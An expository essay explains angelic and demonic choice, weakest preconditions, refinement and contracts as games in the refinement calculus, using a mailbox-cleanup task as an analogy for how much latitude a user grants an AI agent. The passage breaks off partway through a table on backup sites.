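# Angelic and demonic choice as a way to specify which decisions an AI may make

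## Choices that a specification leaves open

A specification states what a piece of work has to achieve rather than how to achieve it. Computer scientists write specifications for programs. A person who gives a task to an AI agent, a system that takes actions on that person's behalf, also writes one, usually in a sentence or two of ordinary language. Almost no specification settles everything, so whoever or whatever does the work makes the remaining choices. The specifier (the person or body that states what is wanted and whose goals determine whether a result is good) therefore needs a way to judge a task whose outcome is still partly open.

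The theory of program correctness has two ways to treat a choice that a specification leaves open. The specifier can treat the choice as *angelic*, assuming that it will go in the specifier's favour whenever a favourable option exists. A choice is *demonic* if the specifier assumes no influence over it, so every option has to be acceptable. The refinement calculus, a mathematical theory for deriving correct programs from specifications, includes both kinds. Its founders wrote about programs and abstract machines, so applying the distinction to an AI agent is an analogy, and it requires exact meanings for a few terms.

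### States, postconditions and latitude

A *state* is a record of everything that matters to the task at one moment. For a program that compares two numbers, the state is the current value of each variable. For a mailbox, it is the free space, the list of messages, and the location of each message. Running a program, or letting an agent act, turns an initial state into a final state. The *postcondition* is the condition that the final state must meet. In its simplest form, a specification consists of a postcondition and a statement of the initial states from which the work may begin.

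*Nondeterminism* means that more than one continuation is possible from the same state and the description does not specify which will occur. Edsger Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) gives the example of a program that sets m to the larger of x and y. It has two rules: if x ≥ y, set m to x; if y ≥ x, set m to y. When x and y are both 7, both rules apply and the program does not specify which one to use, but m becomes 7 either way.

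In another of Dijkstra's examples, the result itself can vary. The program must find a position where a list of values reaches its maximum. Given the values 4, 9, 9, it may report the second position or the third, because the postcondition requires only *a* position where the maximum occurs, not the first one. We can call the set of options that a specification leaves open at a given point the *latitude*. Here the latitude contains the second and third positions.

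### Why specifiers leave choices open

One reason to leave a choice open is to give the implementer freedom. If a specifier doesn't care which maximum the program reports, insisting on the first could needlessly rule out a faster method. Dijkstra was content for the programmer to settle such choices later, for efficiency or any other reason. Jayadev Misra's *Demonic Nondeterminacy* (2003) describes a larger example. Programmers code the fast Fourier transform, a standard procedure in signal processing, quite differently for a sequential machine, for parallel processors with shared memory and for machines that exchange messages. Misra and Mani Chandy found that they could start from one algorithm with many open choices and narrow those choices differently for each platform. A single proof then covered all the resulting programs, given a technical condition about fairness.

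A specification may also leave a choice open because its writer doesn't know how it will be resolved, and often can't find out. For example, when a process waits for a message from any of several other processes, the programmer can't predict which message will come first. The programmer therefore has to describe the arrival as an open choice and write code that gives the right output whichever message arrives. Misra had thought Dijkstra's open choices a needless complication until lectures by Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, supplied this example.

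Leaving a choice open can also make a program shorter. In *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands*, a history of the subject, Apt and Olderog (2022) retell a problem by Wim Feijen. Three alphabetical lists have at least one name in common, and the task is to find the first such name. The program keeps a pointer in each list, starting at the top. If the name at the first pointer comes before the name at the second, the first pointer moves down. The same rule applies to the second and third pointers, and to the third and first. Often two of these rules apply at once, and the program does not specify which to follow. When no rule applies, the first name is no earlier than the second, the second no earlier than the third, and the third no earlier than the first, so all three must be the same. A conventional program would have to put the three tests in some order, which would make the text longer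 and the proof no easier.

People who give tasks to AI agents often have several of these reasons at once. Someone who asks for a tidier mailbox may not care how it gets done, may not know what the mailbox contains, and does not want to write a page of instructions.

### A mailbox with three options

Suppose a user asks an agent to free at least 3 GB in a mailbox without losing a signed contract. The postcondition is that the mailbox has at least 3 GB more free space than before and the contract still exists. The user does not specify a method, and the agent has three available.

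| Option | Space freed | Signed contract |
|---|---|---|
| A: move attachments to a backup | 4 GB | kept |
| B: delete promotions | 3 GB | kept |
| C: delete the oldest mail | 5 GB | lost |

The angelic reading assumes that the chooser is on the user's side and knows enough to tell the options apart. Under this reading, the task is safe to hand over, because the chooser will take A or B, which both meet the postcondition, and not C. A single option that met the postcondition would have been enough, however many others failed it.

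If the user cannot rely on the chooser, the answer is no, because the latitude includes C, which loses the contract, and nothing in the arrangement prevents the chooser from picking it. This is the demonic reading, under which one bad option makes the arrangement unacceptable, however many good options there are. The user can fix the arrangement by removing C, for instance by blocking the deletion of old mail. The remaining options, A and B, are both acceptable, so it no longer matters who chooses between them.

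The same three options, with the same consequences, can therefore make a task safe or unsafe, depending on what the user may assume about the choice. *Trusted latitude* is latitude that the specifier counts on being used well, so the specifier reads it as angelic. *Untrusted latitude* is safe only if every option in it is acceptable, so the specifier reads it as demonic.

Goodwill alone does not justify the angelic reading. An agent may want only to help and still pick C, because C frees the most space and the agent has not noticed that the contract is among the oldest messages. Misra says that a chooser needs "clairvoyance" under the angelic reading, which is about right, because every choice must lead to a good end, even one that becomes visible only several steps later. In the mailbox, the agent must look for the contract before deleting anything, which takes no supernatural gift.

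### From Floyd's algorithms to Back's thesis

The favourable reading is the older of the two. In the article that introduced his machines, Alan Turing mentioned "choice machines", which stop at an ambiguous point until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. Apt and Olderog report that he then confined himself to machines without such points. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott took up the idea in 1959 for finite automata, simple abstract machines that read a word letter by letter. Their nondeterministic automaton accepts a word if at least one of its possible runs ends in an accepting state, even if other runs do not. In 1963 John McCarthy proposed an operator for programming languages that returns either of two values if both are defined, and the defined one if only one is.

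Robert Floyd turned this into a method of programming in 1967. He extended ordinary flowcharts with an instruction that sets a variable to any whole number from 1 up to some limit, and he labeled every end point as a success or a failure. Only the runs that end in success count as computations of the program. One of his example programs places eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. For each column in turn, the program chooses a row from 1 to 8. If an earlier queen attacks that square, the run fails; otherwise the program records the queen and moves on. There are 8⁸ possible sequences of rows, nearly 17 million, and only 92 of them solve the problem. On Floyd's reading the program is correct because its successful runs are exactly the solutions, but it would be incorrect if every run had to succeed.

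The favourable reading assumes lucky choices, which no ordinary computer can make, so a program has to find the right choices another way. Floyd showed how to convert such a flowchart mechanically into a program that backtracks. The program tries a row, and when it gets stuck it returns to an earlier choice and tries another. This can be exponentially slower, according to Black (2020), *nondeterministic algorithm*, an entry in a dictionary of algorithms from the US standards institute NIST. Backtracking also relies on being able to undo a bad choice. A program can easily take a queen off the board, but an agent that has already deleted the oldest mail may be unable to restore it.

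Dijkstra's 1975 paper builds programs from guarded commands, which are instructions that may run only when a condition, the guard, is true. When several guards are true, any of their instructions may run. For the program to be correct, at least one guard must be true and every eligible instruction must lead to an acceptable final state. Dijkstra deliberately gave no rule for choosing among eligible instructions. Apt and Olderog recount that in a 1973 working note he had assumed the selection would happen in "fair random order", so that no eligible instruction would wait forever. A day later he called this a mistake, because proofs that a program finishes became too tricky when they relied on fairness.

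Dijkstra admitted to "considerable mental resistance" to nondeterminacy, because on the early machines he had worked with, a program that behaved differently from one run to the next was a strong sign of faulty hardware. A year later, in a book, he treated nondeterminacy as the normal case and determinacy as a rather dull exception. A biographical article, *Edsger Dijkstra. The Man Who Carried Computer Science on His Shoulders* (2020), suggests that his earlier doctoral work had prepared him for this. It included an interrupt handler, a program that responds to signals from devices at unpredictable moments, which could plausibly have taught him to assume nothing about what comes next.

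The refinement calculus began with Ralph-Johan Back's 1978 doctoral thesis at the University of Helsinki, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development*. Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth had taught programmers to work from a specification to a program in small steps, each of which keeps the program correct. People often judged the steps by intuition, but many steps were too large for that. *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (Back, 1980), a revised version of the thesis, made "is a correct refinement of" an exact relation that one can prove. Refinement means replacing a specification or program with one that guarantees at least everything the first guaranteed. If each version refines the one before it, the last refines the first, so the finished program meets the original specification. In the mailbox example, the specification "do A or B" leaves a choice open, and "do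 B" refines it. The refinement gives up the chance of freeing 4 GB, but "do A or B" guaranteed no more than 3 GB and a safe contract, and "do B" guarantees both.

Back also put specifications and programs into a single language, so that people could reason about a half-finished design, with some choices settled and others open. The method extended Dijkstra's weakest preconditions (the weakest precondition is the set of all starting states from which a program is certain to reach the postcondition) and kept Dijkstra's requirement that the program succeed however the open choices are made. Favourable, or angelic, choice was added later, and by 1993 it appeared alongside demonic choice in the title of a journal article, *Combining angels, demons and miracles in program specifications*.

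### The words "angelic" and "demonic"

Floyd's and Dijkstra's ideas predate the terms "angelic" and "demonic". Dijkstra's 1975 paper uses only the term "non-determinacy". Later writers usually credit the terms to Broy and Wirsing's 1981 conference paper, *On the Algebraic Specification of Nondeterministic Programming Languages*, which uses both in quotation marks, along with a third, "erratic". But the paper is an imperfect source for the present definitions. It deals with programs that may run forever. Its "demonic" version treats a statement that might never finish as if it gave no result, while its "angelic" version counts the results the statement can give and ignores the endless runs. This matches current usage if running forever is the bad outcome. The paper's other labels match less well, since it pairs "demonic" with "backtrack" nondeterminism, and backtracking is now the textbook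 way to implement angelic choice.

It is uncertain whether Manfred Broy and Martin Wirsing coined the words. Their quotation marks could indicate either a new coinage or borrowed slang. In *Edsger W. Dijkstra*, a collection of memories edited by Apt and Hoare (2021), Hoare, who knew Dijkstra for forty years, explains the name without saying who coined it. He ties it to the method of proof, in which a correct program must give the right result even if a malicious demon picks the options.

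Treating a choice as demonic is a proof technique and doesn't imply that the chooser is hostile. In Dijkstra's examples, the chooser is a compiler or a programmer with no stake in the matter. Pedro Ribeiro's *Angelic Processes* (2014) describes demonic choice as part of a contract between users and developers, in which the user cannot force any particular option and has to accept whichever one the developer delivers. Similarly, a specifier who treats a choice as angelic is counting on a good choice, and can be wrong about that, but is not vouching for the chooser's character. The demonic reading is therefore appropriate even for an AI agent with no ill will, if the user has no sound basis for predicting what it will do.

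The angelic reading depends only on whether a good option exists, and the demonic reading only on whether a bad one does. Neither treats the choice as random, with a probability for each option. Computer Things' *The Angels and Demons of Nondeterminism* (2025) points out that anyone who needs to know how likely the bad option is therefore needs more than these readings. Probabilistic models can provide that information.

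## How the refinement calculus reasons about the two kinds of choice

A user can check the mailbox task by eye because it has only three options. Most tasks have more options and several steps, and an early choice may turn out badly only because of a later one. The refinement calculus instead starts from the result the specifier wants and calculates backward, one step at a time, to find the starting states from which that result is certain.

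### Statements as functions

In the textbook *Refinement Calculus*, Back and von Wright (1997) call programs, specifications and mixtures of the two *statements*. They treat a condition as the set of states in which it is true. A statement S is then a function that takes a postcondition q and returns the weakest precondition, written S.q.

If S adds 1 to x and q is "x is at least 10", then the weakest precondition S.q is "x is at least 9". If S.q holds in every starting state, S reaches q from all of them, and if it holds in none, S can't be relied on to reach q from any. The weakest precondition doesn't depend on how S computes its result, so a page of code and a single line count as the same statement if they have the same weakest precondition for every q.

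Six rules cover the basic statements and the ways to combine them:

| Statement | Effect | Weakest precondition for q |
|---|---|---|
| x := e (update) | x takes the value of e | q, with e in place of x |
| S ; T (sequence) | S happens, then T | S.(T.q) |
| {g} (assertion) | nothing if g is true, failure if g is false | g and q |
| [g] (assumption) | nothing if g is true, automatic success if g is false | g implies q |
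| S ⊔ T (angelic choice) | a chooser on the specifier's side takes S or T | S.q or T.q |
| S ⊓ T (demonic choice) | a chooser outside the specifier's influence takes S or T | S.q and T.q |

The rule for a sequence makes the calculation run backwards. For S followed by T to reach q, S must reach a state from which T reaches q, so one works out T.q first and uses it as the goal for S. Suppose a program sets x to x + y and then sets y to y + 1, where x and y are whole numbers from 0 upwards, and the goal is x ≥ y. The goal before the second step is x ≥ y + 1. The goal before the first step is x + y ≥ y + 1, which simplifies to x ≥ 1. The program is therefore certain to succeed whenever x starts at 1 or more.

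An assertion and an assumption can have opposite effects even when they contain the same condition. Suppose the mailbox task begins with the condition "the backup has room". As an assertion, the condition becomes part of the precondition, so the task is certain to succeed only if the backup has room. As an assumption, it makes the precondition easier to meet, because if the backup is full, the task counts as a success whatever happens to the mail. Many agreements work this way, since a party whose stated assumptions turn out false no longer owes anything.

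### "Or" for angelic choice, "and" for demonic choice

Suppose a program can add either 1 or 2 to x, and the goal is x = 2. Adding 1 works if x starts at 1, and adding 2 works if x starts at 0. If the choice is angelic, both starting values work, because the chooser will take whichever option reaches the goal. If the choice is demonic, both options must reach the goal, so no starting value works, because x would have to start at both 1 and 0. If the goal is loosened so that x may end as either 1 or 2, the angelic choice succeeds from −1, 0 and 1. The demonic choice succeeds only from 0, where both options give an acceptable value.

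Often there are too many options to list, or the options depend on the state. A relation R can then link each state to every allowed next state. Back and von Wright write {R} for the angelic version and [R] for the demonic one. From a given state, {R} reaches a goal q if at least one next state allowed by R meets q, while [R] reaches q if every next state allowed by R does. Suppose x may become any whole number greater than x + y, and the goal is x > y. The demonic version is certain to succeed only if x starts at 0 or more, because with a negative x some of the allowed values are too small. The angelic version succeeds from any starting state, because the chooser can always pick a large enough number.

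If an ordinary program is certain to reach p and is also certain to reach q, it is certain to reach both at once. Angelic choice lacks this property because of the "or" in its rule. Starting from x = 0, the choice above can reach x = 1 or x = 2, whichever the specifier wants, but not both. In the same way, a trusted agent that may either delete the promotions or leave the mailbox alone can free 3 GB or keep every message, but it can't do both, even if the user needs both.

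### The mailbox, line by line

Let f be the number of gigabytes freed so far, and let k be true while the signed contract exists. At the start, f is 0 and k is true. The postcondition q is "f ≥ 3 and k". Option A adds 4 to f, and option B adds 3. Option C adds 5 to f and makes k false. The update rule gives the first three lines below, and the choice rules give the rest. Because f is never negative, each condition on f is always true and drops out.

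| Statement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | f + 4 ≥ 3 and k | k |
| B | f + 3 ≥ 3 and k | k |
| C | f + 5 ≥ 3 and false | false |
| A ⊔ B ⊔ C | k or k or false | k |
| A ⊓ B ⊓ C | k and k and false | false |
| A ⊓ B | k and k | k |

The angelic choice succeeds from every state in which the contract still exists, including the actual starting state. The demonic choice among all three options is not guaranteed to succeed from any state, because option C alone gives "false". Once the user removes C, the result is k again.

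A slightly finer model shows another repair besides removing C. Option C loses the contract only because the contract is among the oldest messages. Let o be true when the contract is among them, and let C make k false only if o is true. The calculation for C now gives "k and not o", and so does the demonic choice among all three options. The weakest precondition was false before, but now it describes what the user must arrange. If the user first moves the contract to a folder that option C doesn't touch, o becomes false. By the sequence rule, the whole task then has the precondition k, even though the agent may still choose C.

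### Refinement: which changes are safe

Refinement replaces a statement with one that guarantees at least as much, and weakest preconditions define it exactly. T refines S, written S ⊑ T, if for every postcondition q, every state in S.q is also in T.q. Back and von Wright prove that this relation holds exactly when T is correct for every pair of precondition and postcondition for which S is correct.

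Removing options from a demonic choice is always safe, and so is adding options to an angelic choice. "Safe" here means that no guarantee is lost, whatever the specifier's goal. For a demonic choice, (S ⊓ T).q is "S.q and T.q". Whenever that is true, S.q is true, so S ⊓ T ⊑ S. For an angelic choice, (S ⊔ T).q is "S.q or T.q", which is true whenever S.q is, so S ⊑ S ⊔ T.

In one of the textbook's examples, a specification lets the implementer set x to any value from 0 to 9. Setting x to 3 refines this specification, and so does a demonic choice between 3 and 7. In another example, the specifier's side may raise x to any larger value. Also allowing that side to leave x unchanged refines the statement, because it adds an angelic option.

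The reverse moves can fail, as both do in the mailbox example. Adding C to the demonic choice A ⊓ B changes the result from k to false. Removing A from the angelic choice A ⊔ C leaves only C, so even a well-meaning chooser cannot meet the contract.

Removing C from the angelic choice does this user no harm, but it isn't a refinement. Refinement has to hold for every goal, and a user who wanted 5 GB and didn't care about the contract would need C. Back and von Wright prove the general rule for relations. One demonic choice refines another exactly when all its options are among the other's, and one angelic choice refines another exactly when it includes all the other's options. Adding a really new option to a demonic choice therefore always removes some guarantee, though perhaps not one that a particular specifier needs.

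The proofs are about programs, so applying the rules to an AI agent is an analogy. It leads to opposite advice about new tools and permissions, depending on whether the user trusts the agent's choices. If the user trusts them, adding a tool can't rule out any result the agent could already achieve. If not, the user has to check every tool, and removing one can't make matters worse as long as some option remains. The advice for trusted choices needs caution because the theory's angelic chooser never makes a mistake, while a real agent may choose well among three tools and badly among fifty.

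Treating a choice as angelic instead of demonic is a refinement, provided that there is always at least one option. The calculated result for S ⊔ T is never worse than for S ⊓ T. A user can therefore improve any specification on paper by declaring the agent trustworthy, but the calculus cannot check whether that declaration is justified.

Refinement also allows a replacement to do more than the original. *On the Refinement Calculus*, a 1988 collection of Oxford papers by Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, gives a small example. The original program halves x if x is divisible by 2, or divides x by 3 if x is divisible by 3, and may do either if both conditions hold. The replacement halves x if x is even, and otherwise divides by 3 and drops the remainder. For x = 6, the original could produce 3 or 2, and the replacement always produces 3. For x = 7, the original fails, while the replacement returns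 2. The replacement is still a proper refinement, because the original guaranteed nothing about 7 and any behaviour is at least as good as no guarantee. The same freedom applies to delegated work. If the user's instructions cover only the case where the backup has room, an agent that finds the backup full and deletes everything has not departed from them.

All the statements in the table above are *monotonic*, meaning that a looser goal is never harder to reach. Refining one part of a larger statement therefore refines the larger statement too. If a user has checked that one way of making backups refines another, they can replace the second with the first inside any task without repeating the rest of the calculation. Otherwise, they would have to check each change against the whole task, which would be impractical for large tasks.

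### Swapping sides

The demonic choice among A, B and C failed because one option was bad, so someone who wanted the task to go wrong could have made it go wrong. Back and von Wright express this with the *dual* of a statement. The dual of S is the statement S° for which S°.q is "not S.(not q)". So S° guarantees q exactly when S can't be used to guarantee not q.

Applying the definition to an angelic choice takes three lines:

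- (S ⊔ T)°.q = not (S.(not q) or T.(not q))
- = (not S.(not q)) and (not T.(not q))
- = S°.q and T°.q

The last line is the rule for demonic choice, so taking the dual turns angelic choice into demonic choice. By the same reasoning, it turns demonic choice into angelic choice and assertions into assumptions. A plain update, which involves no choice, is its own dual.

For the mailbox, duality means that the demonic choice is safe exactly when an angelic choice among the same options could not reach "not q", which is a full mailbox or a lost contract. Option C reaches it, so the demonic choice is unsafe. A method for finding good options can also test untrusted latitude if its goal is set to failure. The latitude needs narrowing if the method finds a way to fail, and is safe if a search through all the options finds none.

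The same choice can be angelic or demonic, depending on whose goals the analyst adopts. When a client program sends requests to a server, the client's programmer has to allow for anything the server may do in reply, so the client's choices are angelic and the server's are demonic. The server's programmer has to allow for any request a client may send, so from that side the server's choices are angelic and the client's are demonic.

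### The lattice, and specifications that permit nothing

Refinement is a partial order on statements, so some statements are unrelated. For example, neither setting x to 3 nor setting x to 7 refines the other, since each reaches a goal that the other misses. Any two statements S and T have a demonic choice S ⊓ T, which is the most refined statement that both of them refine, and an angelic choice S ⊔ T, which is the least refined statement that refines them both. An order in which every pair has these two bounds is a *lattice*. Both kinds of choice can therefore be defined from refinement alone.

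The bottom of the lattice is *abort*, whose weakest precondition is false for every goal. It stands for a crash, an endless loop or any other loss of control after which nothing is guaranteed. The top is *magic*, often called the miracle, whose weakest precondition is true for every goal. It achieves every goal from every starting state, including goals that contradict each other, and no computer can run it.

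A demonic choice with no options left is the miracle, because "every option meets q" is true for any q when there is no option that fails to meet it. An angelic choice with no options is abort, since "some option meets q" is then false.

Suppose the mailbox user becomes cautious and forbids the agent to use the backup, delete promotions or delete old mail. Each ban removes an option from a demonic choice, so each is a refinement. After the last ban, the calculation gives true. The arrangement formally guarantees 3 GB of space and a safe contract, but it also guarantees 100 GB of space and a lost contract, because no permitted option remains that could violate either guarantee. In practice the agent will stop, ask for help or break one of the bans, and the calculation doesn't show which.

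Dijkstra ruled out such statements with his "law of the excluded miracle", which requires that the weakest precondition for false, the impossible goal, also be false. Later theorists allowed them again because they simplify the mathematics. Morgan and colleagues compare miracles to negative numbers, which once stood for subtractions that couldn't be done, while Back and von Wright compare them to imaginary numbers.

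Dijkstra's guarded commands show why miracles are useful. In the refinement calculus, each rule of his program for finding the larger of x and y is an assumption (x ≥ y or y ≥ x) followed by an update, and the program makes a demonic choice between the two rules. If x is greater than y, the assumption y ≥ x is false, so the rule that begins with it becomes a miracle. Its weakest precondition is true, and "S.q and true" is S.q, so the rule that doesn't apply drops out of the calculation.

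If every assumption were false, no option would remain and the program would be a miracle. Back and von Wright therefore begin their translation of Dijkstra's construct with an assertion that at least one guard is true. A state with no available option then leads to abort, and the calculation shows a failure. The mailbox user can likewise require that at least one way of freeing space remains allowed.

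Dijkstra imposed other restrictions too, which theorists later dropped one at a time. Back's thesis dropped the ban on choices among infinitely many results. Morgan, Joseph Morris and Greg Nelson admitted miracles in the late 1980s. Theorists could add angelic choice once they dropped the requirement that a program certain to reach each of two goals must be certain to reach both together. In a 1989 paper, Back and von Wright identified the basic statements and the dualities between them. The general theory keeps only one of Dijkstra's restrictions, monotonicity.

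Back and von Wright prove that any monotonic statement that can be described in their logic equals one angelic choice followed by one demonic choice. The angelic chooser picks a set of final states that the statement can guarantee, and the demonic chooser then picks any state in that set. These two moves have the same effect as the original statement, however many times the two sides take turns in it.

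The theorem also helps explain why the calculus uses functions on conditions instead of a list of possible results, which might seem simpler. Knowing only that x may end as 3 or 7 does not settle whether the specifier can have whichever value they prefer or must accept either. Cavalcanti, Woodcock and Dunne show in *Angelic Nondeterminism in the Unifying Theories of Programming* that a relation between initial and final states can represent one kind of choice but not both together. Their solution links each initial state to *sets* of final states, so that one side can choose a set and the other can choose within it.

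### The specification statement

So far the options have been actions such as A, B and C, but specifiers more often describe the result and leave the actions to someone else. Carroll Morgan's *specification statement* makes such a description part of the programming language. It is written [pre, post] and informally means "starting from a state that satisfies pre, finish in a state that satisfies post". Morgan and colleagues define its weakest precondition for a goal q as "pre, and in every final state, post implies q". Because post must imply q in every final state, the choice among the results that post allows is demonic.

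The mailbox task becomes [k, f ≥ 3 and k]. For the goal "f ≥ 3 and k" the weakest precondition is k. If the user also wants to keep the promotions but hasn't said so, the weakest precondition for that goal is false, because deleting the promotions is one of the permitted ways to satisfy post. The promotions may happen to survive, but the specification gives no reason to expect it.

Ordinary underspecification is read as demonic, even though the implementer usually means well. The main reason is that an implementer must pick one of the permitted results and discard the rest. Discarding options is a refinement if the choice is demonic. If it were angelic, a client could be relying on any of the discarded options, so almost every implementation would break a guarantee. Under the demonic reading, the client must be able to accept every permitted result. Ribeiro and Cavalcanti (2018), in *Angelic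 Processes for CSP via the UTP*, add that this includes failure, if the specification permits it.

A program is correct, in this framework, exactly when it refines its specification statement.

Morgan's full notation also has a *frame*, a list of the variables that the implementer may change. If only x is in the frame, the implementer can satisfy the postcondition x = y only by copying y into x. If both variables are in the frame, the implementer may also copy x into y or set both to a third value. These results meet the specification even if the client needed the old value of y. Similarly, if a user asks an agent for a mailbox with 3 GB free, expecting it to change only the mail, the request also permits the agent to buy more storage if it is able to.

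The frame can also make a specification impossible to satisfy. Under Morgan and colleagues' test, a specification is *feasible* if, from every state that satisfies pre, some change to the variables in the frame would satisfy post. In one of their examples, a design mistake leads to a specification that fails this test. A developer wants x to end as 0 and decides that the last step will copy y into x. The step before it must then make y equal to 0, but the original task allowed changes only to x. The remaining specification therefore requires y = 0 and forbids changing y. Each step of the derivation is a correct refinement, but the result is a miracle unless y is already 0. The developer discovers the mistake only when trying to write the code or applying the test.

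### Why a computer can't simply make angelic choices

A compiler can implement a demonic choice by taking the first option on the list, since the specifier has agreed to accept any of them. It can't do this with an angelic choice. In the earlier example, the angelic choice between adding 1 and adding 2, starting from x = 0, can reach either x = 1 or x = 2, depending on which the specifier wants. A program that refined it would also have to be able to reach either value, but a program with no choices left in it produces only one and misses the other goal. Whatever makes the choice therefore needs access to the goal when the program runs.

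A running program may need more than the goal to make an early choice correctly, because it reaches that choice before the steps that follow and needs some way to work out where each option leads. Weakest preconditions are calculated backwards from the end of the program, so the calculation has already covered those later steps when it reaches the choice.

An angelic choice can be handed to a person. Back and von Wright extend Dijkstra's language with angelic statements that work as input requests and menus for a user. In one example, the user may repeatedly subtract 2 or 5 from a number z, as long as z is large enough, and wants to stop at exactly 0. The calculation finds the starting values from which the user can reach 0, in order of the number of moves needed. With no moves, only 0 works. One move adds 2 and 5, and a second adds 4, 7 and 10. Continuing in this way gives 0, 2 and every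 number from 4 upwards. The result guarantees that the user *can* reach 0 from these values, but the user still has to choose correctly. From 5, subtracting 5 finishes at once, whereas subtracting 2 leaves 3, then 1, and then no legal move.

Programs of this kind have been compared to computations with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that supplies correct answers that the computer can't work out itself. Without a user or an oracle, the program has to search, usually by backtracking, as in Floyd's method.

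Computers make one kind of angelic choice all the time. Back and von Wright show that a loop is equivalent to an angelic choice of how many rounds to run. An angelic chooser would pick a sufficient number immediately, but a computer can find one without foresight by trying 0 rounds, then 1, then 2, until it reaches a number that is enough. If no number is enough, the computer runs forever, which counts as failure whether the program is treated as a loop or as an angelic choice.

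Search becomes harder when a program's steps are visible from outside. Ribeiro and Cavalcanti studied angelic choice in CSP, a notation for processes that communicate through shared events. They wanted a choice between "do event a, then finish" and "do event b, then run out of control" always to go to a. The first version of their theory kept the usual principle that past events cannot be undone, and b could still happen. The chooser could then prevent the loss of control, but almost any other behaviour might follow. To make the choice always go to a, they had to give up the principle and allow the history of events to be rewritten.

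## Contracts between agents, and an AI as one of the parties

In the mailbox calculations, each choice was angelic or demonic from the start. When several people and programs share a task, the label depends on who makes the choice and whose goals matter to the analyst. Back and von Wright handle this with *contracts*, which state what each agent may and must do and name the agent who makes each choice. An agent is anything that can change the state and choose between courses of action, so people, programs and AI systems can all be parties.

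### Names on choices, obligations and assumptions

In one of the textbook's examples, a client and a server share two variables, x and y. The client sets x to 0 and then either stops or calls the server. If the client calls, the server sets y to either 1 or 2 and adds y to x, and then the client adds 1 to x. The contract gives the client the choice between stopping and calling, and gives the server the choice between 1 and 2. It doesn't need to name an agent for updates such as "add 1 to x", because they have the same effect whoever performs them.

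Each assertion and assumption also names an agent. An assertion is an obligation on that agent, which *breaches* the contract if the condition is false when the work reaches that point. A false assumption releases only the agent it names. In the mailbox task, the AI agent might assume that the backup has room and be obliged to keep the user's signed contract (from here on "the document", to avoid confusion with the technical sense of "contract"). If the document disappears, the agent is in breach.

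One party's obligation is often another party's assumption. *Reasoning About Interactive Systems* (Back, Mikhajlova and von Wright, 1999) gives the example of a program that computes square roots. The user must enter a non-negative number and a positive margin of error. The system may rely on the input being valid, and must then return a value whose square differs from the number by less than the margin. In a later overview, *Refinement Calculus as a Theory of Contracts*, Back (2010) says that a contract states explicitly "who is to blame if things go wrong".

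### Taking sides

The contract itself is neutral between its parties. To find out what can be achieved under it, the analyst picks the agent whose goals count and treats that agent's choices as angelic and everyone else's as demonic.

Suppose the analyst takes the client's side in the example above. The client can guarantee that x ends as 0 by stopping, or as at least 2 by calling the server. It can't guarantee exactly 2, because the server may set y to 2, and then x ends as 3. If the server is also on the client's side, they can guarantee exactly 2 with the same contract text, because the server will set y to 1.

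A contract may have any number of parties, but two agents are enough for the analysis. Our agent and its allies count as one, and all the others count as the second. As Back and colleagues explain, this means that the allies coordinate their choices to reach a common goal, while the others coordinate theirs against it.

The calculus treats a coalition of allies as one agent with one plan, which rules out mistakes that separate AI agents can make even when each is trustworthy. For example, one of a user's agents might move the document to an archive folder for safety, and another might then empty that folder to free space. Each choice would be sensible given what the agent knew, but together they would lose the document. Treating several AI agents as a single angel therefore requires some way for them to share what they know and what they intend.

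The assumption about everyone else is too pessimistic. Two backup companies that have never heard of each other are unlikely to fail at the worst possible moment for the user, but the analysis has to allow for it. Back and von Wright accept that the others may simply have different priorities. But because we can't influence their choices, "we have to be prepared for the worst" if we want to be certain of reaching a goal. The assumption of hostility comes from this demand for certainty. A user who would accept a high probability of success has less reason to assume hostility, and planning for the worst case has drawbacks.

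Back and von Wright also explain why a computer counts as an agent with free choices even if its program is completely deterministic. Designers of large systems hide each component's internal details from the other components so that they can change those details later. To an outsider who can't see the details, the component's behaviour looks like a series of arbitrary choices. The same reasoning applies to a user who can't predict an AI agent's next action.

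### The contract as a game

Once the analyst has taken sides, the contract sets the rules of a game between an angel and a demon. The angel wins if the final state meets the postcondition, and the demon tries to prevent this. A player who must move but has no legal move loses at once. A player who breaches the contract also loses, and the angel wins if one of its own assumptions turns out to be false.

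A *strategy* specifies the angel's move in every position where it is the angel's turn. It is a *winning* strategy if the angel wins by following it, whatever the demon does. Back and von Wright prove that the angel has a winning strategy from a given starting state exactly when that state satisfies the weakest precondition. The calculations with "and" and "or" can therefore also be used to check whether the angel has a winning strategy.

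The proof covers each way of building a statement. For an angelic choice between S and T, the angel needs a winning strategy for only one of them, and it chooses that one. For a demonic choice, the angel needs a winning strategy for each, since the demon may pick either. For S followed by T, the angel needs a strategy for S that always ends in a state from which it can win T. These are the earlier "or", "and" and sequence rules, stated in terms of strategies.

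The textbook has a small example that shows how much can depend on the angel's skill. A number x starts at 0, and the angel wants it to end as −2 or 2. The demon can only raise x, starting from 0 or above and going no higher than 2. The angel can only lower it, starting from 0 or below and going no lower than −2. The demon begins by picking one of two versions of the game:

- In version one, the demon raises x. The angel then either lowers x or makes the demon raise it again.
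- In version two, the angel either lowers x or makes the demon raise it. The angel must then lower x.

The angel has a winning strategy. In version one, it makes the demon raise x again. If x is 1, the demon has to move to 2, which is the angel's goal, and if x is already 2, the demon has no legal move and loses. In version two, the angel lowers x to −1 and then to −2. If it instead makes the demon raise x in version two, the angel loses, because x is then above 0 and the angel can't lower it. As in the earlier example of subtracting 2s and 5s, a player can start in a winning position and still lose by choosing badly.

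Back and Seceleanu (2004), in *Contracts and games in controller synthesis for discrete systems*, describe a system and its surroundings as a contract, look for a winning strategy, and use that strategy as the controller. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) still uses the terms Angel, for the player we control, and Demon, for the adversary. It prompts a language model to sort the moves of a mathematical game into Angel's and Demon's, so the AI helps to analyse the game but is not one of its players.

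### Who moves first, and who knows what

In one of Back and von Wright's exercises, the demon sets x to any natural number, then the angel sets y to any natural number. The angel wins if the two are equal, so it can always win by copying x. If the angel had to move first, it would have no winning strategy, because the demon could always pick a different number. In logic, this is the difference between "for every x there is an equal y", which is true, and "there is a y equal to every x", which is false.

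The same thing happens with backups. Suppose an AI agent on the user's side has to send attachments to one of two backup sites, East or West, and one site will be down. The agent chooses the site, and nobody on the user's side can influence the outage. The goal is to have a copy on a working site.

| Order of moves | What must be true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits to a site, then the outage occurs | one site works whichever site is down | false |
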